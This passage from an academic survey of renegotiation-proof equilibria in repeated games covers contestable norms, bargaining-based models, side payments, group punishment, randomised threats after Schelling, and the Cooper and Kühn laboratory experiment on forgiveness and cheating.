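A player may also hesitate to suggest forgiveness because of what happens if the other refuses. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, illustrate this with two coworkers, Ann and Bob, whose uncooperative habits give them 0.5 each. Ann could propose a way of cooperating that would give them 1 each. But suppose that if Bob rejects the proposal, their existing norm gives him 2 and Ann 0. Bob would then reject it, so Ann, knowing this, says nothing, and Bob stays silent for the same reason.

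In the formal model, the players act in each period, and then there is a chance that one of them, picked at random, can propose a new plan. If the other player accepts, the plan takes effect in the next period. An equilibrium that keeps to this rule is called a contestable norm. The norm specifies how to act and how to treat proposals, so it can reward a player for refusing one. Its rewards and penalties must also withstand further proposals.

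Safronov and Strulovici work out which outcomes such norms can sustain when the players are very patient and can make proposals very often. Each player has a best outcome among those that give both players at least their minimax payoffs. An outcome is sustainable if each player gets more from it than from the other player's best outcome. If the same outcome is best for both, only that outcome is sustainable, because neither player can profit from rejecting it.

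In the prisoner's dilemma, at the opposite extreme, renegotiation excludes none of the outcomes above the minimax level that sufficiently patient players could sustain without it. Player 2's best outcome gives player 2 about 2.67 and player 1 exactly 0, which is player 1's minimax payoff. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain any feasible outcome worth more than 0 to each, even one that gives them only 0.1 each.

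The frequency of proposals matters more in games between these extremes. Suppose opportunities to propose arrive at rate q. A sustainable outcome must then give each player at least their minimax payoff plus a fraction q/(2 + q) of the gap between that payoff and what they get at the other player's best outcome. The fraction is one half at q = 2 and approaches one as proposals become more frequent. More frequent proposals therefore exclude more of the bad outcomes, but they can't exclude them all unless the players' interests coincide.

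Safronov and Strulovici obtain the same bounds when players respond only to proposals that the existing norm could help to enforce, so the result doesn't require players to take every imaginable proposal seriously. It is harder to establish whether people really lose by suggesting peace, and the paper offers possible applications of the model rather than tests of it. Safronov and Strulovici think people do lose this way where a group treats criticism of a tradition as disrespect or treason, and they suggest that a dictatorship could survive by rewarding citizens who expose a plot.

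### Disagreement and bargaining power

Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, also model the negotiation explicitly, but they let the players pay each other and don't penalise proposals. Each period begins with a negotiation. If the players agree, they choose the sustainable plan with the highest total payoff. If they don't agree, no money changes hands and they follow a default plan, which may be wasteful and may depend on who cheated earlier. The players divide the gain from agreeing, which is the difference between the two plans' total payoffs, in proportion to fixed bargaining weights. Miller and Watson call the result a contractual equilibrium.

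A deviator therefore enters the next negotiation in a worse position. Suppose player 1 has just defected in the prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.5 and equal bargaining weights. By default, player 1 does one round of penance, which leaves player 1 with 0.5 and player 2 with 2.5, or 3 in total. Going straight back to cooperation would give them 4 in total. They agree to this and split the extra 1 equally, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. To reach this division, player 1 makes a single payment of 2, worth 1 in average payoffs.

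The threat still works even though the players renegotiate and the penance never takes place. At δ = 1/2, defecting brings 3 today and a continuation worth 1, for an average of 2, the same as cooperating. But because the deviator gets fairly good terms in the renegotiation, the players need more patience. Full cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2, compared with 1/3 when the players carry out the penance.

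If player 1's bargaining weight rises to 0.6, player 1's payoff after a defection rises from 1 to 1.2. Defecting is then worth 2.1 on average, and at δ = 0.5 the players can no longer sustain an equal split. In this game they can still cooperate by agreeing on a split that favours player 1. Miller and Watson find that in other games a change in bargaining power can greatly alter the total payoff as well as how it is divided.

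The players in this model always reach an agreement on the equilibrium path. Real negotiations sometimes fail and lead to strikes or lockouts. Miller and Watson expect that explaining such failures would require adding features such as overoptimism or private information.

### Side payments

Money helps in a similar way in the older theory. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) adds transfers to two-player games and keeps Farrell and Maskin's demanding SRP standard. If the players are patient and have enough money, an SRP equilibrium always exists, even in games that have none without transfers, and all SRP outcomes are approximately efficient.

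A deviator pays a fine to the injured player, which makes the injured player less willing to forgive. The deviator could refuse to pay and cheat again, so the players also switch for a while to actions that hurt the deviator, which usually lowers their joint payoff. Baliga and Evans consider the objection that a heavily fined player might refuse to pay because the fine seems unfair, even if refusing leaves that player worse off. They reply that the player accepted the rule in advance and then broke it.

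Safronov and Strulovici reach the opposite conclusion about money. In a game where both players want the same outcome, only the efficient norm survives. If the players can also pay each other, a norm can require anyone who proposes a change to pay a fine to whoever rejects it, which makes very inefficient norms sustainable. Money is useful for punishment in both models, but its effect on efficiency depends on whether the players can use it to punish only cheating or also proposals to change the norm.

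### Punishment by a group

In a larger group, many people can punish someone who cheats only one of them. Suppose a firm refuses to pay one of its two workers and both quit. The firm may then try to make a deal with each worker separately. Earlier studies of merchant guilds and of networks in which people exchange favours concluded that renegotiation limits this kind of punishment.

Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, find that renegotiation need not reduce the cooperation a community can sustain. In their main model, everyone has a separate partnership with everyone else, and partners meet at random times and choose how much effort to make for each other. The result holds if everyone can see what happens in every partnership. A cheat has to work for the next partner they meet and gets nothing in return, while all the other partnerships carry on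 as before. This is a group version of penance, and the partner who receives the free work has no reason to cancel it. Ali and colleagues attribute the earlier pessimism partly to the assumption that both partners must behave in the same way during a punishment.

If people can see only their own partnerships, a common threat is contagion, in which anyone who has been cheated stops cooperating with everyone and the breakdown spreads. Any two partners would like to make a private exception and keep cooperating with each other. Ruling out plans that invite such exceptions sacrifices some of the gains from cooperation, but the share lost approaches zero as the community grows. Nothing is lost when one firm deals with many workers who can tell each other what the firm has done.

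Ali and colleagues consider only new agreements that benefit everyone when information is public, and only deals between two partners when it is private. Farrell and Maskin's worry about intermediate coalitions therefore remains. Safronov and Strulovici study group decisions and find that fewer inefficient norms survive when a proposal needs fewer votes to pass, but that under simple majority rule there may be no stable norm.

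### Advice from a biased expert

Recent work applies the older definitions to new settings. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's model of repeated advice, renegotiation prevents the decision-maker from getting close to the best possible payoff because no suitable punishment for lying exists. To achieve that payoff, the expert must always tell the truth and the decision-maker must use the information entirely for their own benefit. A punishment for lying would have to give the decision-maker at least as much, so it would have to be almost the same as the original arrangement, and the expert could still gain by lying.

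The efficient outcomes that survive are compromises in which the expert can tell the truth while the decision-maker chooses something between what the two want. In a standard version of the model, a more biased expert leaves the decision-maker worse off. In another version, where the expert always wants a higher action, greater uncertainty about the facts hurts the decision-maker and helps the expert. Without renegotiation, neither the bias nor the uncertainty would affect the best payoff a patient decision-maker could get.

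Kivinen and Kuzmics use WRP because most researchers accept it as a minimum requirement, so an outcome that fails it also fails every stricter test. But their result doesn't automatically extend to the theories of Pearce, Asheim, or Safronov and Strulovici, because those theories allow some plans that fail WRP.

### Conclusions that survive a change of model

Under all of these theories, sufficiently patient players can cooperate fully, or almost fully, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The patience required varies. In Miller and Watson's model, for example, it rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

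Penance is also fairly robust. It works as an actual punishment under WRP and SRP, as a default that the players bargain away in Miller and Watson's model, and as a punishment by a whole community in the model of Ali and colleagues. The main challenge to it is equal bargaining power, which may let a deviator insist on milder terms. Penance also avoids a technical weakness of the original theory because it doesn't involve randomising. Farrell and Maskin assumed that players can see the probabilities with which others choose their actions. Safronov and Strulovici give an example in which every efficient WRP equilibrium disappears if players see only the actions.

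The models disagree, however, about punishments that hurt both sides. These punishments fail under WRP, but they can survive if forgiving once would undermine the next threat, if an old norm can return after a reconciliation, or if proposing peace carries a penalty. Judging whether two real parties would cancel such a punishment therefore requires knowing what each expects after a refused offer and whether they would trust a new agreement made just after the old one was broken, as well as whether both would gain.

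## Does making a punishment random protect it from being forgiven?

In a probabilistic threat, a deviation brings punishment only with probability p, and otherwise the players go back to cooperating. Before the draw, the expected damage can be small even if the punishment itself is ruinous. But if the draw calls for punishment, the players still have a reason to renegotiate, because they face the whole punishment and the deviation it was supposed to prevent has already happened.

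### How small a chance can deter

Suppose that after a defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both players watch a random draw. With probability p they defect forever, and otherwise they return to cooperation at once. A player who defects gets 3 today. From tomorrow, that player's average payoff is 0 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. Cooperation therefore holds when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 2δ(1 − p), which means p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

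At δ = 0.9, the smallest p that deters defection is about 5.6%. A player who defects gains 1 today but loses 2 in every later period if permanent defection follows. Those losses are worth 20 when permanent defection starts and 18 one period earlier, when the player chooses, so a 1 in 18 chance of them cancels the gain. The required chance falls as players become more patient, from 50% at δ = 0.5 to about 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

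Now suppose that when a punishment falls due, the players forgive it with probability r. A defector then faces permanent defection with probability p(1 − r), which must be at least 5.6% for the threat to work. If p is 10%, the threat fails once r exceeds about 44%.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Highest forgiveness probability (r) that still deters, at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 88.9% |
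| 20% | 72.2% |
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 5.6% | about 0% |

At δ = 0.9, the threat to punish every defection with permanent defection is so much stronger than necessary that it works even if the players forgive nine defections out of ten. If the threat is instead to punish with a probability close to the minimum needed for deterrence, even occasional forgiveness makes defection profitable.

Someone might choose a small p because threats can fail. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat, unlike a promise, burdens the person who makes it when it fails rather than when it succeeds. An excessive threat would do no harm if threats always worked, but the threatener may have misjudged the other side, or the other side may not have understood the threat.

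Schelling's formulas show how a threatener can do better by making punishment less likely. Suppose the threatener gets 1 if a rival gives way and 0 if the rival stands firm and goes unpunished. The rival gets 0 by giving way and 1 by standing firm unpunished. If the threat is carried out, each gets −9. Any chance of punishment above 10% will then make a rational rival give way. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the rival will stand firm however likely punishment is. Threatening certain punishment is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 to the threatener, which is worse than the 0 from making no threat. Threatening a chance just above 10% is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.62. Lowering the probability of punishment also limits the damage from false alarms, if it makes them rarer too.

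Schelling assumes in this argument that the threatener can commit to the lottery. Without that commitment, somebody still has to carry out the punishment after the draw.

### Before the draw and after it

The players can forgive before the draw or after it. If they talk before the draw, they compare the lottery, which gives each of them an average payoff of 2(1 − p), with a return to cooperation, which gives each of them 2. At p = 10% the lottery is worth 1.8 to each, so both would rather skip it. The same is true of any lottery between cooperation and an outcome that is worse for both. Lowering p reduces the players' joint gain from cancelling, but the gain is positive at any p above zero, so the threat is not weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP).

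After an unlucky draw, the players are in the same position as under ordinary grim trigger, however unlikely that draw was. At δ = 0.9 and p = 10%, cancelling the punishment is worth 2 in total payoff to each player before the draw and 20 after it.

Players can therefore undermine the threat even if they never talk before the draw. If a defector is sure that the players will forgive after an unlucky draw, r is 1 and the lottery has no effect.

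Schelling describes randomisation as a way to scale down a punishment that can't be divided. Someone who has only a grenade, when tear gas would be enough, can threaten a small chance of setting it off. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, a 10% chance of permanent defection gives each player the same expected loss as one certain round of mutual defection, which is 2. Before the draw, the players have equal reason to cancel either threat. But if the draw triggers permanent defection, they have ten times as much to gain from forgiving as they would before a single round of defection, so the two threats are interchangeable only if the players can't reconsider after the draw.

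### When renegotiation has a cost

Renegotiating may take time, require lawyers or expose the parties to prosecution. Suppose it lowers each player's total by a fixed 5. Before the draw, cancelling would save each player only 2, which is less than the 5 they would lose by renegotiating, so they let the lottery go ahead. After an unlucky draw, cancelling would save each of them 20, so they renegotiate and return to cooperation instead of carrying out the punishment.

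A defector who foresees that the players will cancel the punishment expects a 10% chance of paying the cancellation cost of 5 next period. That is equivalent to losing 0.45 today, which is less than the 1 gained by defecting, so the threat doesn't deter. If cancelling cost more than about 11, a 10% chance of paying that cost next period would be enough to deter defection. The players would still cancel the permanent defection after an unlucky draw, unless cancelling cost them more than 20.

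If renegotiating still costs 5, a single certain round of mutual defection works better than a random punishment. Cancelling it would save each player only 2, so neither would renegotiate. The loss of 2 next period, equivalent to 1.8 today, is still enough to deter cheating. When renegotiation has a fixed cost, a small certain punishment can survive where a large unlikely one with the same expected loss doesn't. Randomising makes sense mainly when no small punishment is available, as with Schelling's grenade.

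The players may also fail to forgive when forgiving is worth far more than it costs. *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (1998) models two parties who face transaction costs when they negotiate. At some cost levels, the only equilibrium is one in which the parties never agree, even though agreement would be efficient. At other levels they can agree, but there are always equilibria in which they never do and others in which they take arbitrarily long. Forgiveness that would save each side 20 at a cost of 5 is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and r could lie between 0 and 1.

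There is some experimental evidence that costly communication helps people keep agreements. McCutcheon (1997) argues that antitrust law may help the firms it is meant to restrain. If the law makes it costly for firms to discuss prices, they may find it harder to negotiate an end to a price war, which makes the threat of one more credible. Andersson and Wengström (2007) studied this argument in *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion* by having pairs of participants act as competing firms and setting the cost of communicating at zero, low or high. When messages cost more, participants sent fewer of them, but they charged significantly higher prices and their agreements were more stable.

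These results agree with McCutcheon's prediction, but Andersson (2008) concludes in *Bargaining and Communication in Games* that the experiment does not support the mechanism she proposed. The experiment varied the cost of communicating, not specifically the cost of forgiving a cheat, so the higher prices could have another cause. For example, people may take an agreement more seriously if they had to pay to make it.

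### Harm that neither side controls

In Schelling's best-known kind of random threat, which he calls a threat that leaves something to chance, the threatener doesn't get to decide after the draw whether to punish. He argues that a threatener must normally say that it *will* act, because saying that it *may* act admits that it will still have a choice. The other side can then guess that the threatener will choose not to carry out a punishment that hurts both. The exception is a danger that the threatener can't fully control.

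Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. If the wrong number comes up, the box starts a total war. The box runs until the other side meets the threatener's demands, and the threatener has no other way to stop it. Because the wrong number starts the war automatically, the two sides have no chance to forgive between the spin and the harm. A program that nobody can alter might work the same way.

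Renegotiation can still shorten the time the relationship is at risk. Suppose each period of the prisoner's dilemma lasts a month. A defection starts a dispute that has a 1% chance each day of destroying the relationship for good, leaving both players with 0 in every later month. If they settle first, they return to cooperation the next month. At δ = 0.9, deterrence again requires a total risk of at least 5.6%.

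| Days before the players settle | Chance that the relationship ends | Defector's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | +0.82 |
| 5 | 4.9% | +0.12 |
| 6 | 5.9% | −0.05 |
| 10 | 9.6% | −0.72 |
| 30 | 26.0% | −3.69 |

The last column subtracts the expected loss from the immediate gain of 1. If the players need at least six days to settle, the threat deters defection, even though both will try to end the dispute as soon as they can. If they can settle in five days or fewer, a player gains by defecting. The threat could still deter defection with only two days of exposure, but the daily risk would have to be about 2.8%.

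Settling can never save each player the 20 that it would save after an unlucky draw in the ordinary lottery, because nobody can reverse the full loss once it happens. At the start of the month, settling at once would save each player at most about 5.2, the expected loss from thirty days of risk, and this amount falls as the days pass.

The threat therefore depends on some minimum delay that the players can't negotiate away. Schelling gives the example of a driver threatened by an armed hitchhiker. The driver speeds up until there is a real danger of a fatal crash and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out the window. Even if the hitchhiker decides to obey, it takes a moment to understand the demand and comply, and both are at risk in the meantime. The driver must choose a speed dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but safe enough to bear for that long.

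In this example, the driver wants a quick settlement because the danger ends when the hitchhiker gives in. In a repeated relationship, a quick settlement weakens deterrence if it restores the old terms and lets the deviator keep the gain. If the deviator must instead compensate the injured side to end the danger, the prospect of settling early no longer makes the deviation attractive.

Schelling applies the idea to limited war between nuclear powers. Even if neither side would deliberately start a total war, fighting a limited one raises the chance that they will do so unintentionally. He argues that governments might lose control in a crisis because leaders act on incomplete evidence and may respond to a false alarm, or because officials with delegated authority may not make the choice the leader would have made. The two governments may also commit themselves to incompatible positions before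 either understands how firmly the other is committed.

Surviving a crisis in which punishment was left to chance doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary or make the next crisis safe. An ordinary threat loses credibility more easily, because if the threatener had a clear choice to punish and didn't, the other side learns that the threatener prefers not to.

The argument applies to a real crisis only to the extent that nobody controls the danger. A dispute may look like a lottery but still end with a leader deciding whether to take the last step. Both sides could then agree to stop before that step, even after everything else had gone wrong, so the threat would have the same weakness as the lottery followed by permanent defection.

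### Random prices in a Bertrand duopoly

Schelling distinguishes between randomness that reduces the expected size of a threatened punishment and randomness that keeps an opponent from predicting a player's move in a game of pure conflict. The second kind makes a renegotiation-proof punishment possible in the Bertrand duopoly, where the firm with the lower price takes the whole market.

Farrell and Maskin assume that the firms have no costs and that total sales are 2 − p when the lower price is p, so the firm charging it earns p(2 − p). The most the firms can earn together is 1, at a price of 1. Suppose they share this equally and firm 1 then undercuts the agreed price. Firm 2 could punish it by taking the whole market at some fixed price, but firm 1 could charge slightly less and earn almost what firm 2 would have. If firm 2 earns at least its usual 0.5 from the punishment, firm 1 can earn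 about 0.5 by resisting, which is no worse than cooperating. With fixed prices and costless renegotiation, the only WRP equilibrium is the one in which neither firm makes a profit.

Firm 2 can solve this problem by making its price unpredictable. During the punishment, firm 1 charges more than 1 and sells nothing. Firm 2 charges 1 with probability 40% and otherwise picks a random price between about 0.23 and 1. It chooses the probabilities so that firm 1 can't expect to earn more than 0.4 at any price, compared with the 0.5 it would have earned by cooperating. For example, if firm 1 resists by charging 0.5, it earns 0.75 when firm 2's price is higher. That happens about 53% of the time, so firm 1 earns 0.4 on average.

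Firm 2 earns more when it punishes. If c is the most that firm 1 can earn by resisting, Farrell and Maskin find that firm 2 can earn up to

c(1 − ln c),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At c = 0.4 this is about 0.77, well above firm 2's usual 0.5. Firm 2 therefore has no reason to forgive, and patient firms can sustain an equal split.

The method does not work for very unequal splits. If firm 1's usual share is only 0.2, firm 2 must hold firm 1 below 0.2 when firm 1 resists. The formula then gives firm 2 at most about 0.52, but firm 2 would earn 0.8 by forgiving and returning to the agreement. A collusive agreement is WRP only if each firm's share s satisfies s(2 − ln s) > 1, so each must get more than about 32% of the profit. In the Cournot version, where the firms choose quantities, each needed only a little more than 11%.

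In each period of punishment at c = 0.4, firm 2 has a 20% chance of drawing a price that earns it less than 0.5. But in Farrell and Maskin's model, the firms can't negotiate between drawing a price and charging it. When they next talk, that period's profit is settled, and firm 2 can expect 0.77 from another period of punishment. If they could talk after a bad draw but before setting their prices, firm 2 might prefer to forgive, at least in the last period of the punishment.

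Firm 2 is also tempted to cheat while punishing. As long as firm 1 stays out of the market, firm 2 would earn most by charging 1 every time. But firm 1 would notice, because Farrell and Maskin let players see each other's probabilities, and it could then predict the price and resist profitably.

The punishment is also wasteful. The firms could earn 1 together, but they earn only about 0.77 on average while firm 2 varies its price. No punishment can avoid this waste, because fixed prices don't deter firms from deviating, and random prices sometimes fall below the profit-maximising level. This is one reason the game has no strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium for patient firms.

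In the advertising game, wasteful punishments could still be SRP because they gave the injured firm as much as it could get under any WRP agreement, while holding the deviator well below its worst efficient share. No punishment in the Bertrand game does both. The best efficient share that a firm can sustain is about 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the other. Firm 2 can earn 0.68 during a punishment only if firm 1 can earn 0.32 by resisting. Any harsher punishment gives firm 2 less than 0.68, and both firms would then prefer some other WRP equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin omit the full proof that no SRP equilibrium exists and print a simpler one, which shows only that no single equilibrium is SRP at every δ close enough to 1.

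### Price steps and small costs

Random prices are needed only if a firm can undercut its rival by an arbitrarily small amount. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, show that if prices come in discrete steps, weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) rules out none of the relevant subgame-perfect outcomes.

Suppose that firms can change their prices only in steps of 0.01 and normally earn 0.5 each. Firm 2 punishes firm 1 by charging 0.30 and earns 0.51. Firm 1 can resist by charging 0.29, but then it earns only about 0.496. Firm 2 therefore does slightly better by punishing than by forgiving, and firm 1 does slightly worse by resisting than by cooperating. Farrell and Maskin require these conditions for a WRP punishment, and the small gap between the two prices reverses the result by allowing patient firms to meet them without randomising.

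A small cost of renegotiating has a similar effect. In *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games*, Andersson and Wengström (2010) find that sufficiently patient firms can sustain any collusive profit, however low the cost. They contrast this with McCutcheon's conclusion that the cost must be substantial.

In the earlier example, a renegotiation cost of 5 could not protect a random punishment, but a smaller cost can be enough when the injured side loses less by punishing. Suppose prices are continuous again and firm 2 punishes firm 1 for two periods by charging a price that earns firm 2 0.49 per period. Firm 1 earns nothing in those periods, so it loses about 1, more than the 0.5 it gained by cheating. Firm 2 gives up only 0.01 per period, or about 0.02 in total. If renegotiating would cost firm 2 more than that, it prefers to carry out the punishment. At δ = 0.99, firm 1 also prefers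 accepting the punishment to resisting it. If the firms are more patient, firm 2's loss can be even closer to zero, so an even smaller renegotiation cost is enough.

### Random punishments that survive

The lottery over permanent defection fails because the injured player loses 20 after an unlucky draw, however unlikely that draw was. In the Bertrand game, the injured firm expects to gain from the punishment whenever it has a chance to renegotiate. If the players can talk freely and still undo the harm, a random punishment survives only if it leaves the injured side no worse off each time they could renegotiate.

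In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can keep the lottery but replace permanent defection with penance, in which only the deviator cooperates for a set time. At δ = 0.9, a 5.7% chance of ten periods of penance deters defection, almost the same probability as permanent defection required. If penance is drawn, the deviator would strongly prefer to be forgiven, but the injured player gains about 6.5 in total by refusing.

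## Do people forgive after being cheated, and does cheating then rise?

Renegotiation weakens a threat when players forgive cheating and the prospect of forgiveness encourages more of it. Both should have happened in the experiment that Cooper and Kühn (2014) report in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*. Participants did forgive often, but they cheated less when they had the chance to renegotiate.

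### A pricing game with two periods

Two players act as competing firms, and in both periods each chooses a low, medium or high price. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| Own price | Period 1: other Low | Period 1: other Medium | Period 1: other High | Period 2: other Low | Period 2: other Medium | Period 2: other High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
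| **Medium** | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| **High** | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

If the players played only period one, both would choose Low, the only Nash equilibrium. In period two, any pair of matching prices is stable, and both players prefer High to Medium and Medium to Low. Cooper and Kühn derived the period-two payoffs from an endless repetition of the first game, so period two represents the whole future of the relationship.

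The game works like Ray's two-period example, where a bad outcome in the second period serves as the punishment. Two players who choose High in both periods get 60 + 120 = 180 each. A player who agrees to High but switches to Medium in period one gets 114 in that period. If both then choose Low, the cheat gets a total of 144, so the threat of Low deters cheating. If both choose Medium instead, the cheat gets 204, so that threat is too weak. A cheat whose partner forgives completely gets 234.

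The players cannot use penance here, because no stable outcome in period two favours the player who was cheated. The only punishments are Low and Medium, and each hurts both players equally. If the players can talk before period two, they should agree on High whatever happened in period one. Anyone who expects this should cheat in period one, so cooperation should disappear. Cooper and Kühn chose the payoffs to make this prediction as stark as possible, and they point out that renegotiation would do less damage to cooperation in many other games.

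### The five treatments

The participants were 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University. Most of them played the game 20 times, with a randomly chosen partner each time. They saw letters instead of price labels, and the instructions didn't mention firms.

Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and cooperation collapsed. By round 10, 86% of players chose Low in period one and only 4% chose High. From round 11 onward, the rules depended on the treatment:

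- In the first treatment, players still could not communicate.
- In the second, each player could send one fixed message before period one, proposing a price for each player in that period.
- In the third, the fixed message could also propose prices for period two, depending on whether the players had followed the proposal for period one.
- In the fourth, players could chat freely before period one.
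- In the fifth, they could chat freely before period one and again before period two.

Only the fifth treatment allowed renegotiation. It was otherwise the same as the fourth, so comparing the two isolates the effect of a second conversation.

### More forgiveness and less cheating

Cooper and Kühn counted a player as cheating if the pair agreed on High for period one and the player then chose something lower. The table's third column covers players who kept such an agreement while their partner broke it.

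| Communication | Pairs that agreed on prices | Cheated players who still chose High in period 2 | Choice of High in period 1, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 51% | 9% | Rose at first, then almost disappeared |
| Fixed messages with punishments | 55% | 33% | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| One chat | 98% | 45% | Fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Two chats | 100% | 65% | Highest of all, with no decline |

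The first step of the renegotiation argument therefore held. When one player had cheated and the pair could talk again, someone proposed High for period two in 89% of the conversations. After such a proposal, 64% of the pairs chose High together, compared with 14% when nobody proposed it. About half of these conversations included an apology from the cheater, and nearly as many included an excuse.

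Forgiveness also became more common with experience. In rounds 16 to 20, 75% of cheated players in the two-chat treatment kept the high price, compared with 39% in the one-chat treatment. The samples are fairly small, since one-sided cheating occurred 65 times with two chats and 99 times with one across all ten rounds.

The expected rise in cheating did not occur. By Cooper and Kühn's figures, players who had agreed on a high price cheated roughly 30% of the time in the one-chat treatment, but only about 15% of the time in the two-chat treatment, where cheating was low from the start and stayed low.

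Cooper and Kühn report in *Online Appendix* that period-one prices in the one-chat and two-chat treatments did not differ significantly in rounds 11 and 12, but did in every later pair of rounds. The second chat seems to have prevented a decline in prices rather than raised them immediately. In the one-chat treatment, prices fell and then returned to their initial level by rounds 19 and 20, but were still lower than with two chats.

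### Was forgiveness common enough to make cheating pay?

Cheating might have stayed rare because the remaining risk of punishment was enough to deter it, so it helps to work out how much players can forgive in this game before cheating becomes worthwhile.

Let r again be the forgiveness probability, and suppose that an honest player would get 180. If the players always choose the same price in period two, a cheat gets 120 when forgiven and 30 when punished with Low. Cheating then pays when

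114 + 120r + 30(1 − r) > 180, which means r > 40%.

A cheat who can't talk to the injured player may not know which price that player will choose. If the cheat chooses High and the injured player chooses anything lower, the cheat gets only 4 instead of 30. Cheating is then profitable only when r is above about 53%.

The 65% forgiveness rate in the two-chat treatment is above both limits. At that rate, a cheat would earn 13 to 23 points more than an honest player. The 45% rate in the one-chat treatment lies between the limits, so cheating there could be profitable or unprofitable, depending on how well the cheat guessed. Some injured players also chose Medium, which is a milder punishment than Low if the cheat expects it.

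Actual earnings lead to the same conclusion. In rounds 11 and 12 of the two-chat treatment, players who broke an agreement earned on average 10 points more over both periods than players who kept one. In rounds 15 and 16, they earned 35 points more. In the one-chat treatment, the gain from cheating fell from 31 points at the start to 12 at the end. It was positive there partly because honest players ran a considerable risk of being cheated.

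A second chat made cheating more profitable by the later rounds, as the theory predicts, but most players still didn't cheat. They may not have had enough time to learn that cheating was profitable. They had at most ten rounds with communication, and two of the three sessions with a second chat ended early, after 16 and 18 rounds, because of a two-hour limit. But cheating didn't trend upward as the gain from it grew.

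### Rebukes as a punishment

Cooper and Kühn attribute the result to what else players said in the second conversation. Of the players cheated by their partner, 73% told the partner off for cheating or lying, often in harsh language. One of the milder messages was "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas".

A rebuke, like penance, hurts the deviator without hurting the injured player, who may even enjoy sending it. Renegotiation gives the injured player no reason to withhold it, since both players can return to the high price afterward. The standard theory leaves out this punishment because it includes only the payoffs in the table.

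Among cheated players, 42% of those who sent a rebuke also chose a price below High in period two, compared with 22% of those who didn't send one, so rebukes didn't simply replace lower prices. The angriest players may have used both punishments, while others forgave and used neither.

The threats players made before period one also fit this explanation. In the one-chat treatment, 14% of conversations contained an explicit threat to choose Low after a deviation. Receiving a threat reduced the chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. In the two-chat treatment, fewer than 2% of conversations contained such a threat, and receiving one had no significant effect. Players may have understood that they would probably talk their way out of mutual punishment.

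Vague threats, which didn't name a price, had the opposite pattern. They had no significant effect with one chat, but with two chats, receiving such a threat reduced cheating by about 25 percentage points. Cooper and Kühn suggest that players took these threats as warnings of a rebuke. But vague threats appeared in fewer than 7% of conversations, and cooperation was already high before players used them much, so they can't explain most of the difference between the treatments.

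The explanation is weakest for the participants who received rebukes. Of the 76 participants in the two-chat treatment, 20 received at least one. These 20 cheated on 49% of their agreements overall and on 52% after their first rebuke. If rebukes had deterred them, their cheating should have fallen afterwards.

The other 56 participants never received a rebuke and cheated on only 2% of their agreements. Cooper and Kühn infer that most of them probably stayed honest to avoid being rebuked. The rebukes these participants sent offer some support for this, since people who think a rebuke is worth sending may also dislike receiving one. They rebuked 80% of the partners who cheated them, while the 20 regular cheats rebuked only 42%.

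But comparing the groups provides little evidence about deterrence. Most cheats received a rebuke, so those who never received one will mainly be people who seldom cheated, whatever their reasons. Some of them might have been just as honest if nobody could complain.

The comparison between treatments is better evidence. The treatments did not differ significantly in the first ten rounds, so they probably contained similar mixtures of people. If so, some players who kept their agreements in the two-chat treatment would have broken them with only one chat. Expecting a second chat changed their behaviour, plausibly because they wanted to avoid a rebuke.

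Another possible explanation is that it is harder to cheat someone if you will have to talk to them immediately afterwards, even if they are polite. Distrust may also spread if players who have just lost money to a cheat protect themselves by choosing a lower price against the next partner, so a small early difference in cheating could grow over ten rounds. Separating these explanations would require a treatment in which players could propose a new price freely but could not express anger.

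The stakes were also small. Players received a dollar for every 130 points, so the 54 points gained immediately by undercutting a partner were worth about 42 cents. In the two-chat treatment, cheating earned 8 to 27 cents more than honesty on average. A mild dislike of being insulted could outweigh that sum, but it might not outweigh the profit from undercutting a real cartel.

Cooper and Kühn are cautious about applying the result to companies. Managers may see a broken price agreement as part of the game, as poker players see a bluff, and so may not feel that it deserves anger. They also answer to colleagues, whose opinion may matter more to them than a competitor's. And the share of people who would cheat regardless of complaints could be higher in business than among undergraduates.

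### Fixed messages and the opposite result

A second opportunity to communicate had a more damaging effect in an earlier experiment. *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) also used a two-stage game, in which participants could communicate either only before the first stage or also between the stages, depending on the treatment.

Sending or receiving a message before the game significantly increased cooperation when players could not communicate again. The effect was significantly smaller when they could. Early messages therefore seem less credible when players can reconsider them later, as renegotiation theory predicts. An earlier version of the paper, *More Communication, Less Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007), made the stronger claim that messages before the game had a significant effect only when players could not communicate again.

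The two experiments differ in what players could write. Cooper and Kühn point out that Andersson and Wengström allowed only a limited set of messages and found less cooperation when players could renegotiate. A player who can choose only from a list of proposed actions can offer forgiveness but can't express anger, so renegotiation cancels the ordinary punishment without adding a new one.

To see whether this could explain the conflict, Cooper and Kühn ran a follow-up with their own game and participants from the same population. They repeated the treatment with fixed messages about punishments, but after seeing the result of period one, each player could send another fixed message stating an intended price for period two. This neither raised nor lowered cooperation compared with the original treatment.

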